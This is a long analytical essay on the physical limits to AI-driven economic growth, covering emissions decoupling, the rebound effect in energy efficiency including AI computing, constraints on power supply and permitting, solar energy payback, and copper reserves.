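Growth of 3% is close to the recent world average. Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then.

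Even the figure for ordinary growth is higher than some of the fastest sustained falls in the studies above. The United Kingdom's carbon intensity fell by 5.3% a year between 2013 and 2019. In the Czech Republic, materials used per unit of GDP fell by about 4.3% a year from 1990 to 2006, as the end of communism transformed the economy. The Czech rate is based on figures from Kovanda and colleagues, cited by Haberl and colleagues.

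China is the most relevant precedent for 10% growth. Yu and colleagues, in the same review, found that its GDP grew 19.5-fold between 1978 and 2010, or about 9.7% a year, while its energy use grew 4.7-fold. Energy use per unit of GDP therefore fell by about 4.4% a year, but total energy use still rose by 5% a year. If an AI boom followed the same path with the same mix of fuels, emissions would double about every 14 years.

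These rates may not limit an economy that AI has transformed, because intensity is an average over old and new equipment, and in a fast-growing economy most equipment is soon new. The last column of the table shows the effect in the first year. Suppose existing equipment produces 100 units of output and emits 100 units of carbon dioxide, and its owners scrap 7% of it. The rest emits 93 units. For total emissions to fall to 95, new equipment can emit only 2. With 3% growth, the new equipment has to produce 10 units of output and can emit 0.2 for each, 80% less than existing equipment does. With 30% growth, it has to produce 37 units and can emit only about 0.05 for each.

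Tenfold faster growth therefore raises the standard for new equipment from 80% cleaner to 95% cleaner. That is demanding, but much less so than one would expect from the fall in average intensity. The economy also needs almost four times as much clean equipment that year, which may be harder to achieve.

New electricity supply already comes close to this standard. Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in world electricity generation in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that emissions from power stations fell 0.9% that year, although global emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose 0.7%.

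The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that cheap clean electricity is rapidly reducing emissions from the sources that produce about 60% of the total, mainly power generation and road transport. Progress is slower in heavy industry, aviation, shipping and agriculture, which produce the other 40%. The kind of boom that Binder and others expect would put pressure on heavy industry, because robots that build factories need a lot of steel and cement. Growth that came mostly from better software would put much less pressure on it.

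Vogel and Hickel doubt that rich countries can speed up decoupling enough, because replacing power stations and vehicles takes factories, skilled labour and materials. AI and robots are supposed to provide the factories and skilled labour, so anyone who thinks they could make the economy grow by 30% a year should also expect them to build clean equipment far faster than people have so far.

But emissions fall in the example only because owners scrap some of the old equipment, and they would have a strong reason to keep old plants running in a boom when electricity is scarce. Clean supply also has to keep up with demand. If energy demand grew three times as fast as it does now and the amount of clean technology added each year stayed the same, that technology would offset only about two-ninths of the extra emissions instead of two-thirds.

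Starting in the early 2000s, as China industrialised, world emissions grew as fast as GDP for more than a decade. They had grown more slowly than GDP for most of the previous 40 years. Haberl and colleagues found that rapid industrialisation often makes material use grow as fast as the economy or faster. A boom in robots and factories would be more like rapid industrialisation than like the recent growth of rich countries, where services make up most of the economy.

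Clean energy would not solve the materials problem, because solar panels, batteries and robots are made of materials too. If mineral use kept growing in step with GDP, 30% annual growth would double it about every 2.6 years. Even if total material use grew only half as fast as the economy, as the footprint data suggest, it would double about every five years.

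## Do efficiency gains reduce total resource use?

A more efficient machine needs less energy or material to do the same work, but total resource use may still grow. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal economically would raise consumption. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect, as many people then did, that better engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer.

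His main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so these engines burned almost no coal in total. Within a century, engineers made steam engines 10 to 15 times more efficient, and it became profitable to use them in mines, waterworks and factories. Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making more than 30 times as much iron.

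Jevons also explained how greater efficiency raises total coal use. An iron furnace that needs less coal earns its owner a higher profit, which attracts investors who build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and cheap iron helps other industries that burn coal. He made an exception for the coal people burned at home, about a third of the total, because he thought most of what they saved would remain for later generations.

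### How savings get lost

Suppose a household spends $2,000 a year on petrol and buys a car that uses half as much per kilometre. It expects to save $1,000. But driving is now cheaper, so the household drives 20% more and spends $1,200. This direct rebound effect cancels $200, or 20%, of the expected saving. The household spends the other $800 on things such as flights and furniture, which also take energy to supply. If supplying them takes as much energy as $100 of petrol contains, this indirect rebound effect cancels another 10%.

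When millions of households buy fuel-efficient cars, the price of petrol falls, which gives everyone else a reason to use more. Cheaper transport may also help firms grow. The economy-wide rebound effect includes all these responses.

Energy use equals the amount of a service people use divided by the amount of service each unit of energy provides. If efficiency doubles, energy use therefore falls only if demand for the service less than doubles. More generally, if efficiency rises *k*-fold and demand rises *m*-fold, energy use becomes *m*/*k* of what it was, whereas with unchanged demand it would have become 1/*k*. The share of the expected saving that disappears is:

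rebound = (*m*/*k* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) = (*m* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

The factory in the earlier example, which halved its energy use per product and sold 40% more, had a rebound of 40%. If lamps become twice as efficient and people use two and a half times as much light, electricity use rises from 100 units to 125 and the rebound is 150%, which is backfire.

By this formula, Scottish iron had a rebound of more than 1,000%. But the formula attributes all the growth in demand to efficiency, and demand for iron would have grown anyway as Britain built railways. To measure rebound properly, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if efficiency had not improved.

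The direct effect alone is unlikely to cause backfire when energy is a small share of a service's cost. If fuel accounts for 20% of an air fare, halving an aircraft's fuel use lowers the fare by only 10%. Airlines would use more fuel than before only if that 10% cut more than doubled demand for flights.

### Estimates for whole economies

Researchers can measure the direct rebound effect fairly well by studying how people respond to the price of petrol or electricity. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed the studies they considered most reliable. Most of those from rich countries imply a direct rebound of 5% to 25%.

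The economy-wide effect is much harder to measure. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. Most used general-equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for how producers and consumers respond to prices across an economy. Researchers run such a model twice, once with improved energy efficiency and once without, and compare the energy use.

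| Method | Number of studies | Average rebound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-equilibrium models | 21 | 58% | Results depend on assumptions about how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy |
| Other models of the economy | 4 | 62% | Several are highly simplified |
| Statistical analysis of past data | 4 | 104% | It is hard to separate efficiency from other causes |
| Growth accounting, which attributes past growth to its sources | 4 | 46% | It probably misses part of the rebound |

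Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. One statistical study produced estimates from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues rightly call implausible. They give particular weight to a model by Barker and colleagues that simulated actual efficiency policies around the world and produced a rebound of about 50% by 2030. Overall, Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings.

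Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern (2021), in *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions*, used a statistical method that needs fewer assumptions. In US data on energy use, GDP and energy prices from 1973 to 2016, they looked for sudden changes in energy use that neither GDP nor prices could explain. They interpreted these as changes in efficiency and tracked energy use afterwards. After four years, it was back to about where it would have been without the improvement, a rebound of around 100%.

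This is the best evidence that efficiency may save no energy in the long run. Its weak point is that it interprets unexplained changes in energy use as changes in efficiency, when a shift from steelmaking to services could also reduce energy use without any machine becoming more efficient. The result also covers only one country.

Gillingham and colleagues are more sceptical of large estimates. They don't expect total rebound to exceed 60% in most cases: 30% from consumers' direct and indirect responses, 25% from lower energy prices and 5% from extra economic growth. They found no convincing evidence of backfire across an economy. They argue that models mostly reproduce their builders' assumptions, and that historical data cannot easily separate the effect of efficiency from that of rising incomes. This problem with historical data also applies to the results Bruns, Moneta and Stern published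 later.

One review's average estimate is about the same as the other's likely maximum, so the two are closer than they first appear. Much of the remaining gap comes from the growth effect. Gillingham and colleagues expect this effect to be small because firms usually need energy together with machines and workers, and can't easily use more energy in place of them. They admit that very little is known about whether efficiency leads to further inventions, which could make the effect larger.

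Estimates also depend on the area they cover. In two similar models, the rebound was about 30% for the United Kingdom and more than 130% for Scotland. Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its power companies become more efficient, they can sell much more there. Some of those sales replace electricity that others would have generated, so backfire in Scotland does not necessarily mean backfire for Britain as a whole.

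It seems reasonable to plan for rebound to cancel about half of the expected energy savings, with a real possibility that it cancels close to 100%. If rebound is 58%, engineers have to find savings of about 24 units to reduce energy use by 10. In most of the climate mitigation scenarios that Brockway and colleagues examined, energy use per unit of GDP falls by more than 2.4% a year in the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971. The models behind these scenarios leave out some or most of the causes of rebound. Countries that want everyone to consume at rich-country levels should therefore expect to need more clean energy than the scenarios suggest.

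Rebound in emissions can differ from rebound in energy. In a model of Swedish households, rebound cancelled 40% of the energy savings, but carbon emissions rose overall. Swedish electricity is very clean, so saving it prevents few emissions, and households spend the money they save on things that pollute more.

### AI computing in 2025

AI computing has become more efficient far faster than steam engines did. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and those built mainly for AI used about 50% more. Global electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

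If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, AI-focused data centres would have performed about 15 times as many tasks, because 1.5 divided by 0.1 is 15. The rebound formula then gives (15 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 156%. A rebound above 100% would indicate backfire, but this calculation has several problems.

First, the mix of tasks changed a great deal. Spencer and Singh estimate that the chips running one open model use 0.05 watt-hours of electricity for a simple text answer and 7.6 when the model reasons at length before answering. The chips use about 50 watt-hours when the model also works as an agent, carrying out several steps by itself. One such job uses about as much electricity as 1,000 simple answers.

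Simple answers also account for very little of data centres' electricity use. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion AI queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use 3.6 terawatt-hours a year even at a generous 1 watt-hour each. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. A tenfold efficiency gain in answering simple questions would therefore barely change the total, whether or not people responded by asking more questions.

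The most advanced AI data centres cost far more to build than to power. Spencer and Singh put their construction cost at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. Spread over five years, that is about $9,000 a year, while a kilowatt of continuous power costs about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Saving electricity alone would therefore hardly make AI cheaper. Prices fall much more than that because better software also needs less time on expensive chips, so demand is growing in response to general progress in computing, not just energy efficiency.

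AI also gained new abilities that people would have wanted even at the old prices. Major providers reported three times as many users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, partly because they hoped for future sales.

To see how much these other causes matter, suppose AI-focused data centres used 100 units of electricity and the number of tasks would have tripled even without better efficiency. Electricity use would then have reached 300 units. A tenfold efficiency gain would have cut that to 30 if it had not led to any extra use, but actual use was 150. The extra use cancelled 120 of the 270 units of expected savings, a rebound of 44%. If the number of tasks would otherwise have stayed the same, the rebound would be 156%. The 2025 figures fit both cases, and they amount to backfire only if electricity use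 would have grown by less than 50% without the efficiency gains.

Older data on computing are ambiguous in the same way. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites figures showing that data-centre workloads rose by 340% while energy use rose by only 20% to 70%. Efficiency may have prevented most of the growth in energy use, but on Jevons's reasoning, much of the extra work may have been worth doing only because computing had become cheaper. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency did limit energy use while demand for computing was limited, but no longer does.

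A 2022 Meta paper, cited in *Expert Assessment* (2025), reported that the company's electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains because those gains encouraged new uses.

Shortages probably pushed the rebound in 2025 towards 100%. A company that cannot get enough chips or grid connections will run its data centres at full power whether or not its models become more efficient, and it will use any gain to perform more tasks. Its electricity use then depends on how much data-centre capacity it builds. Over several years, efficiency gains could increase total electricity use through Jevons's mechanism, if higher profits from each data centre lead investors to build more of them.

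### AI-enabled savings in the rest of the economy

AI can also save energy elsewhere, for example by planning lorry routes, adjusting the heating in office buildings or predicting temperatures in blast furnaces. Spencer and Singh estimate that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. This is about 3% of the 450 EJ that final users consume today. The estimate extrapolates from case studies, and many energy companies still lack the data and skilled staff to adopt the same applications.

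The 13.5 EJ is also a figure before rebound.

| Economy-wide rebound | Yearly savings left in 2035 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10.1 EJ |
| 58%, the average for general-equilibrium models | 5.7 EJ |
| 100%, as Bruns, Moneta and Stern found for the United States | None |

The lowest rebound estimate in the table may be too low for AI. Most rebound models assume that a technology saves energy and nothing else. Brockway and colleagues note that the effect could be larger when a technology also makes workers or machines more productive, as AI companies promise AI will.

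Driverless taxis could use more fuel in total even if each ride used less. Suppose a taxi ride costs $20, including $2 for fuel and $12 for the driver. Smoother driving by AI might save a tenth of the fuel, which would reduce the fare by 20 cents, but removing the driver would reduce it by $12. If people then took twice as many rides, the taxis would use 80% more fuel. Passengers in private driverless cars could also work or sleep on the way, so they might accept longer journeys. *Expert Assessment* calls extra consumption that results from saved time the "spare time rebound effect".

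AI could raise energy use far more by making the whole economy grow. Using OECD projections, Spencer and Singh estimate that AI might make world GDP 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, which would add 6 to 19 EJ to yearly energy demand. They warn against subtracting the savings from this figure because the two estimates differ in scope and uncertainty. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect AI to reduce energy use overall.

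In these projections, energy demand rises by only about 0.7% for each extra 1% of GDP, because most of the growth comes from services in rich countries. The industrial boom that Binder and others describe would be much larger and would require far more steel and machinery. Even if the 0.7 ratio held, a world economy twice its expected size would use about 60% more energy. Sixty percent of today's consumption is roughly 280 EJ, about 20 times what the known AI applications could save.

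### When people have enough

Efficiency gains save the most resources where people already have as much of a service as they want. Gillingham and colleagues describe a field experiment by the economist Lucas Davis in which households received more efficient washing machines. The households' response implied that a 10% fall in the cost of washing clothes leads to only about 0.6% more washing, since people wash clothes when they are dirty. Similarly, a household that already lights every room has little reason to double its use of light when it switches to LED bulbs.

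The effect of efficiency gains on energy use varies between services. In a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances, electricity use fell by 7% after people replaced their refrigerators but rose after they replaced their air conditioners. Refrigerators run all day anyway, whereas many families had probably been limiting their use of air conditioning. The new appliances may also have been larger or quieter, so efficiency may not explain the whole difference.

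For families who were too hot, using more electricity is a benefit. AI can help meet everyone's needs by making services cheaper only if people who had too little of those services use more. The rebound should shrink as they get closer to having enough, since most basic needs are limited.

People can eat only so many calories, but as they get richer they often replace some grain and beans with meat. Cattle eat several kilograms of feed for each kilogram of beef, so demand for farmland can keep growing long after everyone has enough to eat.

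Energy use as a whole shows signs of saturation in rich countries. Spencer and Singh report that energy use per person there has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. Better technology and a shift towards services explain much of the fall, though some of it reflects factories moving abroad. This trend is encouraging for the high-income claim because it suggests that people can get richer without using ever more energy domestically.

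But new services can add demand even after demand for existing ones levels off, and AI may add an especially large amount. The number of answers a person can read in a day once limited chatbot use. Agents can work overnight without anyone waiting for a reply, and they can start tasks for other agents. Unless governments cap total computing use, demand could therefore keep growing as long as the extra work is worth more than the chips and electricity it requires.

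## How fast can energy supply grow?

Sunlight could power an economy many times larger than today's, but people first have to build the panels, batteries and cables to use it. AI companies are an early test of how long that takes, because they have plenty of money and want electricity immediately.

### Why AI companies have to wait for power

The IEA projected in April 2026 that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total. Its November estimate was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

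The world as a whole is adding enough electricity for data centres. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects total consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. On the April projection, data centres account for about 9% of that increase, or 93 TWh a year. Renewables alone should add about 1,000 TWh a year, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

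The difficulty is delivering enough power to particular places. Kauf (2026) shows in *Powering the Digital Economy* that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that developers in Britain have proposed 140 data centres that could together need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Developers will probably abandon many of these projects, but grid companies still have to deal with the applications.

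O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, report how long the main components take.

| What a developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1–2 years |
| Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity | 2–3 years |
| The data centre itself | 2–3 years |
| A new high-voltage line or substation | About 4–6 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |

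A company can therefore finish a data centre years before the power line that is meant to supply it. Some American developers plan to generate electricity on site from gas instead. They have proposed about 70 GW of such plants but are building only 5.6 GW, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The wait for gas turbines is also about as long as the wait for a new power line.

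Manufacturers could shorten these waits by building more factories, but they are cautious. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and a company that doubled its capacity would lose heavily if the AI boom ended before the new factory paid for itself. Robots could build the factory faster, but they wouldn't reduce that risk. AI companies could take on some of the risk by paying for turbines years in advance.

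Some solutions need little construction. A grid company can connect a data centre sooner if the owner agrees to take less power from the grid when it is full. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which would help them do this. AI can also help grid operators send more electricity through existing lines.

In the meantime, the need for speed favours fossil fuels. Data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, according to the IEA outlook described in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Their electricity use roughly doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by almost a fifth. This is only relative decoupling, because total emissions still rise.

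### Solar power and batteries

Solar power is the fastest-growing large source of electricity. Installed capacity reached 2,393 GW in 2025, and installation costs have fallen by 88% since 2010 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*). The world added roughly 500 GW in 2025. Panels produce on average about 14% of their rated power because of nights, clouds and winter, so the 2,393 GW can generate about 2,900 TWh a year, or a tenth of the world's electricity.

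Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, put the solar market's growth at about 27% a year. If installed capacity kept growing at that rate, solar panels would generate 32,000 TWh a year by the end of 2035, more than the world's entire electricity use in 2025. That would strongly support the needs claim. For example, cooling will cause about 40% of the growth in useful energy consumption over the next decade, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, and people need it most when the sun is strong.

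The IEA expects slower growth, with 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is 600 GW a year, only slightly more than in 2025, and it implies that total capacity grows by about 16% a year. The IEA has underestimated solar power many times before. But *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) reports that annual additions will fall in 2026 for the first time since 2018 because of policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan. The fall has little to do with sunlight or with the world's capacity to make panels, which already exceeded 1,000 GW a year in 2024.

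Both paths are far slower than the boom Binder describes, where the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years. To achieve that with solar power alone, the world would have to install about 5,700 GW a year, nearly ten times what the IEA expects.

Cheap solar power only partly supports the claim that prices will fall to near zero. Philipps and Warmuth find that panel prices fall by about 27% each time cumulative production doubles, so tenfold production would make panels about 64% cheaper. But a solar farm also needs frames, cables, land and a grid connection. If panels make up a third of its cost and the other costs stay the same, the whole farm gets only about 21% cheaper. Delivering solar electricity after dark costs extra.

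Cheaper batteries have greatly reduced that extra cost. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $110 in 2025. A 1 GW data centre that ran on batteries for 16 hours a day would need 16 million kilowatt-hours of storage, which would cost about $1.8 billion. Its owner can easily afford that, since such a data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion to build. Several cloudy days in a row are harder to cover, because each day without sun takes another 24 million kilowatt-hours.

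### Nuclear power and fusion

Nuclear reactors run day and night, but in most recent years the world has connected fewer than 10 GW of new ones. Reactors worldwide produce a little over 80% of their rated power on average, so 10 GW of them generate about 72 TWh a year. The 500 GW of solar panels added in 2025 can generate more than eight times as much.

Nuclear power can grow much faster than this. France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from under 10% in the mid-1970s to about three-quarters in 1990 by building similar reactors one after another. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia took about 11 years to build and cost more than $30 billion, while Chinese companies often finish a reactor in five to seven years. These differences suggest that experienced workers and stable designs matter a lot, and robots might be able to supply both. Technology companies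 have signed contracts for electricity from existing reactors and from small modular reactors, according to Kauf. Manufacturers hope to make the small reactors mostly in factories, but few are operating anywhere.

Hassabis lists fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, among the things AI could help deliver. In 2022 an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times the energy that the fusion released. In the same year, Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers used AI to control the shape of the hot gas in a different kind of fusion machine, so AI can help with at least part of the engineering.

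Nobody sells electricity from fusion yet, and a breakthrough would take time to affect the energy supply. If a 1 GW plant opened in 2030 and the number of plants doubled every two years, fusion plants would generate as much electricity as the world uses today by around 2053. Fusion could matter a lot for the high-income claim in the second half of the century, but it can hardly help Musk meet his 2036 date.

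### How long earlier energy transitions took

Past changes of fuel took generations. According to the energy historian Vaclav Smil, coal took about 60 years to grow from 5% of the world's energy to 50%, which it reached around 1900. Natural gas took about 55 years to grow from 5% to 25%. New fuels also tended to add to old ones rather than replace them. People now burn about eight times as much coal as they did in 1900.

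Solar power is breaking this pattern in electricity, where its share rose from about 1% in 2015 to nearly 10% in 2025. It is too early to tell whether it will do the same in the energy supply as a whole. Solar panels deliver less than 2% of the energy people use, but a unit of electricity often replaces two or three units of fuel. Adjusted for this, solar has barely reached the 5% share where Smil's comparison begins. If it kept growing by 27% a year, it would go from 5% to 50% of today's energy use in about ten years, six times faster than coal did. But growth rates usually fall as an industry gets larger, and total energy use is also growing.

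According to Evans, the IEA expects renewables combined to become the world's largest energy source only in the early 2040s. Coal will probably still be the largest source of electricity in 2030. One reason the shift is slow is that power stations, furnaces and lorries last for decades, so switching sooner means scrapping working equipment.

### The energy-payback limit

Even with unlimited factories and workers, the energy needed to make panels would limit how fast solar power could grow. Philipps and Warmuth estimate that a solar installation takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture required. It lasts about 20 years, so it produces a large surplus over its life, but the factory needs energy before the installation generates any.

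Suppose the world's panels generate 100 units of energy a year, and each takes *T* years to repay the energy used to make it. To grow by a fraction *g* in a year, manufacturers have to make panels that will generate 100 × *g* units annually. Making them takes 100 × *g* × *T* units, so:

share of output spent on growth = *g* × *T*

If *T* is one year, growth of 30% a year takes 30 of the 100 units, leaving 70 for everything else, and growth of 100% takes all 100. Replacing old panels adds little while solar power is growing fast, because the panels that wear out date from 20 years earlier, when there were far fewer.

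This simple version assumes that panels made this year start working next year. If each panel starts working as soon as it is finished, it can help power the factories within the same year, and growth can be somewhat faster. The shortest possible doubling time is then 0.69 × *T*, or just over eight months if *T* is one year. The table uses this version to show how much of solar panels' output would have to go into making more panels to keep up with the expansions that advocates of a robot economy describe.

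| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Share of output if *T* = 1 year | Share of output if *T* = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | Solar power's growth of 27% a year | 24% | 12% |
| 1.2 years | Binder, with factories running all week and people consuming some output | 58% | 29% |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar, with today's physical technology | 69% | 35% |
| 9 months | Binder, with all output reinvested | 92% | 46% |
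| 7 months | Binder, without buildings and services for human workers | 119% (impossible) | 59% |

Solar power's recent growth is well below the limit, but the robot economies come close to it, and Binder's fastest one exceeds it. An economy powered only by the sun could not grow that fast with today's panels. This does not refute Binder, whose model includes the energy industries but uses data from an economy that runs mostly on fossil fuels. Storage and power lines also take energy to make, and if they raised *T* to 18 months, a solar-powered economy could not quite double once a year.

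Energy payback isn't what keeps solar power from growing faster today, because other energy sources can power panel production. About 1% of the energy people use today would be enough to make roughly 1,300 GW of panels a year, more than twice what the world installs. Energy payback would become a serious limit only when solar panels supplied most of the energy in an economy that was still doubling every year or so.

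Better technology could also shorten the payback time. Manufacturers already use much less silicon per watt than they used to, and ordinary panels now turn almost 25% of sunlight into electricity, up from about 17% ten years ago. For an economy to double every week, as Davidson and Hadshar think might eventually be possible, *T* would have to be less than about ten days. Physics does not rule this out. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in a few days on sunlight, although it doesn't have to supply energy to anything else.

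Fast growth would also leave people with less energy at first, though not for long. If solar panels doubled every year and 69% of their output went into building more panels, 31 of every 100 units of energy would be left for other uses. That would rise to 62 units after one year and 124 after two, more than the 100 units people would have had without growth. The energy-payback limit can therefore delay what the high-income claim predicts, but it gives little reason to think the claim will fail.

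### Permission to build

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict the construction of data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger about pollution.

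Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists measures of this kind ranging from outright bans and limits on megawatts to zoning decisions and purely advisory questions, so the result does not mean that 40 places banned data centres. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where people already object to a project, so the votes are weak evidence of what Americans in general think. They do strongly suggest that opponents usually win when they can force a vote.

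A company that loses to local opposition over a data centre can try another town or country, but people outside the United States object too. In February 2026, residents of Johor, a centre of the industry in Malaysia, protested against data centres' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Power lines are harder to relocate than data centres, because they need permission along the whole route. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 885 kilometres that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to the US government in 2008 and could not start construction until 2023, which they planned to finish in about three years. If robots had built it ten times faster, the project would have taken a little over 15 years instead of about 18.

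AI could also shorten some of the time before construction. It can design a route, draft environmental studies and calculate how a new power station would affect the grid, and officials could use it to check applications. But it cannot shorten a legally required 90-day public consultation or make a landowner agree to sell. It may also cause delays, since opponents can use it to write objections and lawsuits.

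Governments can change these rules, and some already allow much faster construction. A government that wanted rapid growth could approve power lines in months and overrule local objections, which is partly why Binder doubts that refusals could stop an industrial boom everywhere. Companies can also try to win consent from people who mainly fear higher bills by paying for the new lines a data centre needs and contributing to local electricity costs. Residents who object to losing farmland, or to having no say in the decision, would be much harder to persuade with money.

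## Are there enough minerals, and can they be mined in time?

Solar farms, power lines and data centres need metal as well as permission to build. Copper is a good test of whether there is enough metal, because it carries the current in most motors, transformers and household wiring.

### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that people can extract profitably now or might be able to later. Resources include deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Reserves are the part that companies could extract profitably today. Both are tiny compared with the total amount of the material in Earth's crust, nearly all of which is spread thinly through ordinary rock.

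*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and 2025 mine output at 23 million. Identified resources, which include the reserves, hold about 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists expect another 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits. The top kilometre of the continents contains roughly 11 trillion tonnes, but only about 28 grams per tonne of rock.

Copper reserves equal 43 years of mining at the current rate, but this figure does not predict when copper will run out. In 1970 the world had reserves of 280 million tonnes and mined about 6 million a year, so the same calculation would have given an exhaustion date around 2017. Mines have produced 712 million tonnes since 1970, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large as they were then.

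The USGS compares reserves to a "working inventory". Companies must drill many expensive holes to prove that a deposit is worth mining, so they do this only for ore they expect to need in the next few decades. Higher prices and better technology also turn rock that wasn't worth mining into reserves.

### Copper for ten billion rich people

Growth makes these times much shorter. The table shows how many years each quantity would last if mine output started at 23 million tonnes a year and grew at a steady rate. In the last column, output doubles every year, the pace at which Davidson and Hadshar think robots could multiply.

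| Copper available | No growth | 3% a year | 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (0.98 billion tonnes) | 43 | 28 | 17 | 5.5 |
| Identified resources (1.5 billion) | 65 | 37 | 21 | 6 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources (5 billion) | 217 | 68 | 33 | 8 |

If output doubled every year, five times as much copper would sustain that growth for only a little over two more years. A robot economy growing that fast would have to switch to other materials almost immediately.

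The high-income claim depends more on how much copper people need to have in use. Estimates for rich countries range from about 140 to 300 kilograms per person, in buildings, cars, appliances and power grids. A rough calculation from Flanagan's figures falls within that range. Americans used about 1.9 million tonnes a year from 2021 to 2025, or 5.6 kilograms each. If copper stays in use for 35 years on average, that adds up to about 200 kilograms per person.

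Providing ten billion people with 200 kilograms each would take 2 billion tonnes. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes so far, and if half of that is still in use, mines would have to supply another 1.6 billion tonnes. This is more than current reserves and slightly more than identified resources, but only about a third of the total that geologists expect.

Geology therefore doesn't rule out a rich-country standard of living for everyone, but mining the 1.6 billion tonnes of copper needed would take 70 years at today's rate. If copper in use grew in proportion to output, Binder's much higher target of ten times today's physical output would require about 4 billion tonnes, nearly three-quarters of all expected resources.

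### Forecasts of shortages

In its 2026 minerals outlook, the IEA projects that under today's policies mines will supply about 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035, according to *Acid test* (2026). GTR's *Copper market faces "major risks" at supply shortage looms* reports that the previous edition projected a gap of 30%, or 40% if governments pursued net zero. New projects in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo account for most of the improvement. Langford reports in the mining publication Skillings that the IEA still expects a tighter market in the next few years, because of a chemical shortage and demand from AI infrastructure.

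Lithium also faces a supply gap, which the IEA put at 40% for 2035 in its previous outlook, while it expected supplies of several other energy minerals to keep up with demand (BEST Magazine's *Lithium and copper supply below demand*). A cobalt gap has since appeared. The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains* attributes it to the Congolese government's export quota, so geology had little to do with it.

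These gaps are the difference between projected demand and the expected output of mines that companies already operate or plan. Buyers can't use more copper than is available, so prices would rise until companies opened more mines and some customers used less. The forecasts are evidence against near-zero prices in the 2030s, but not evidence that the world is running out of minerals.

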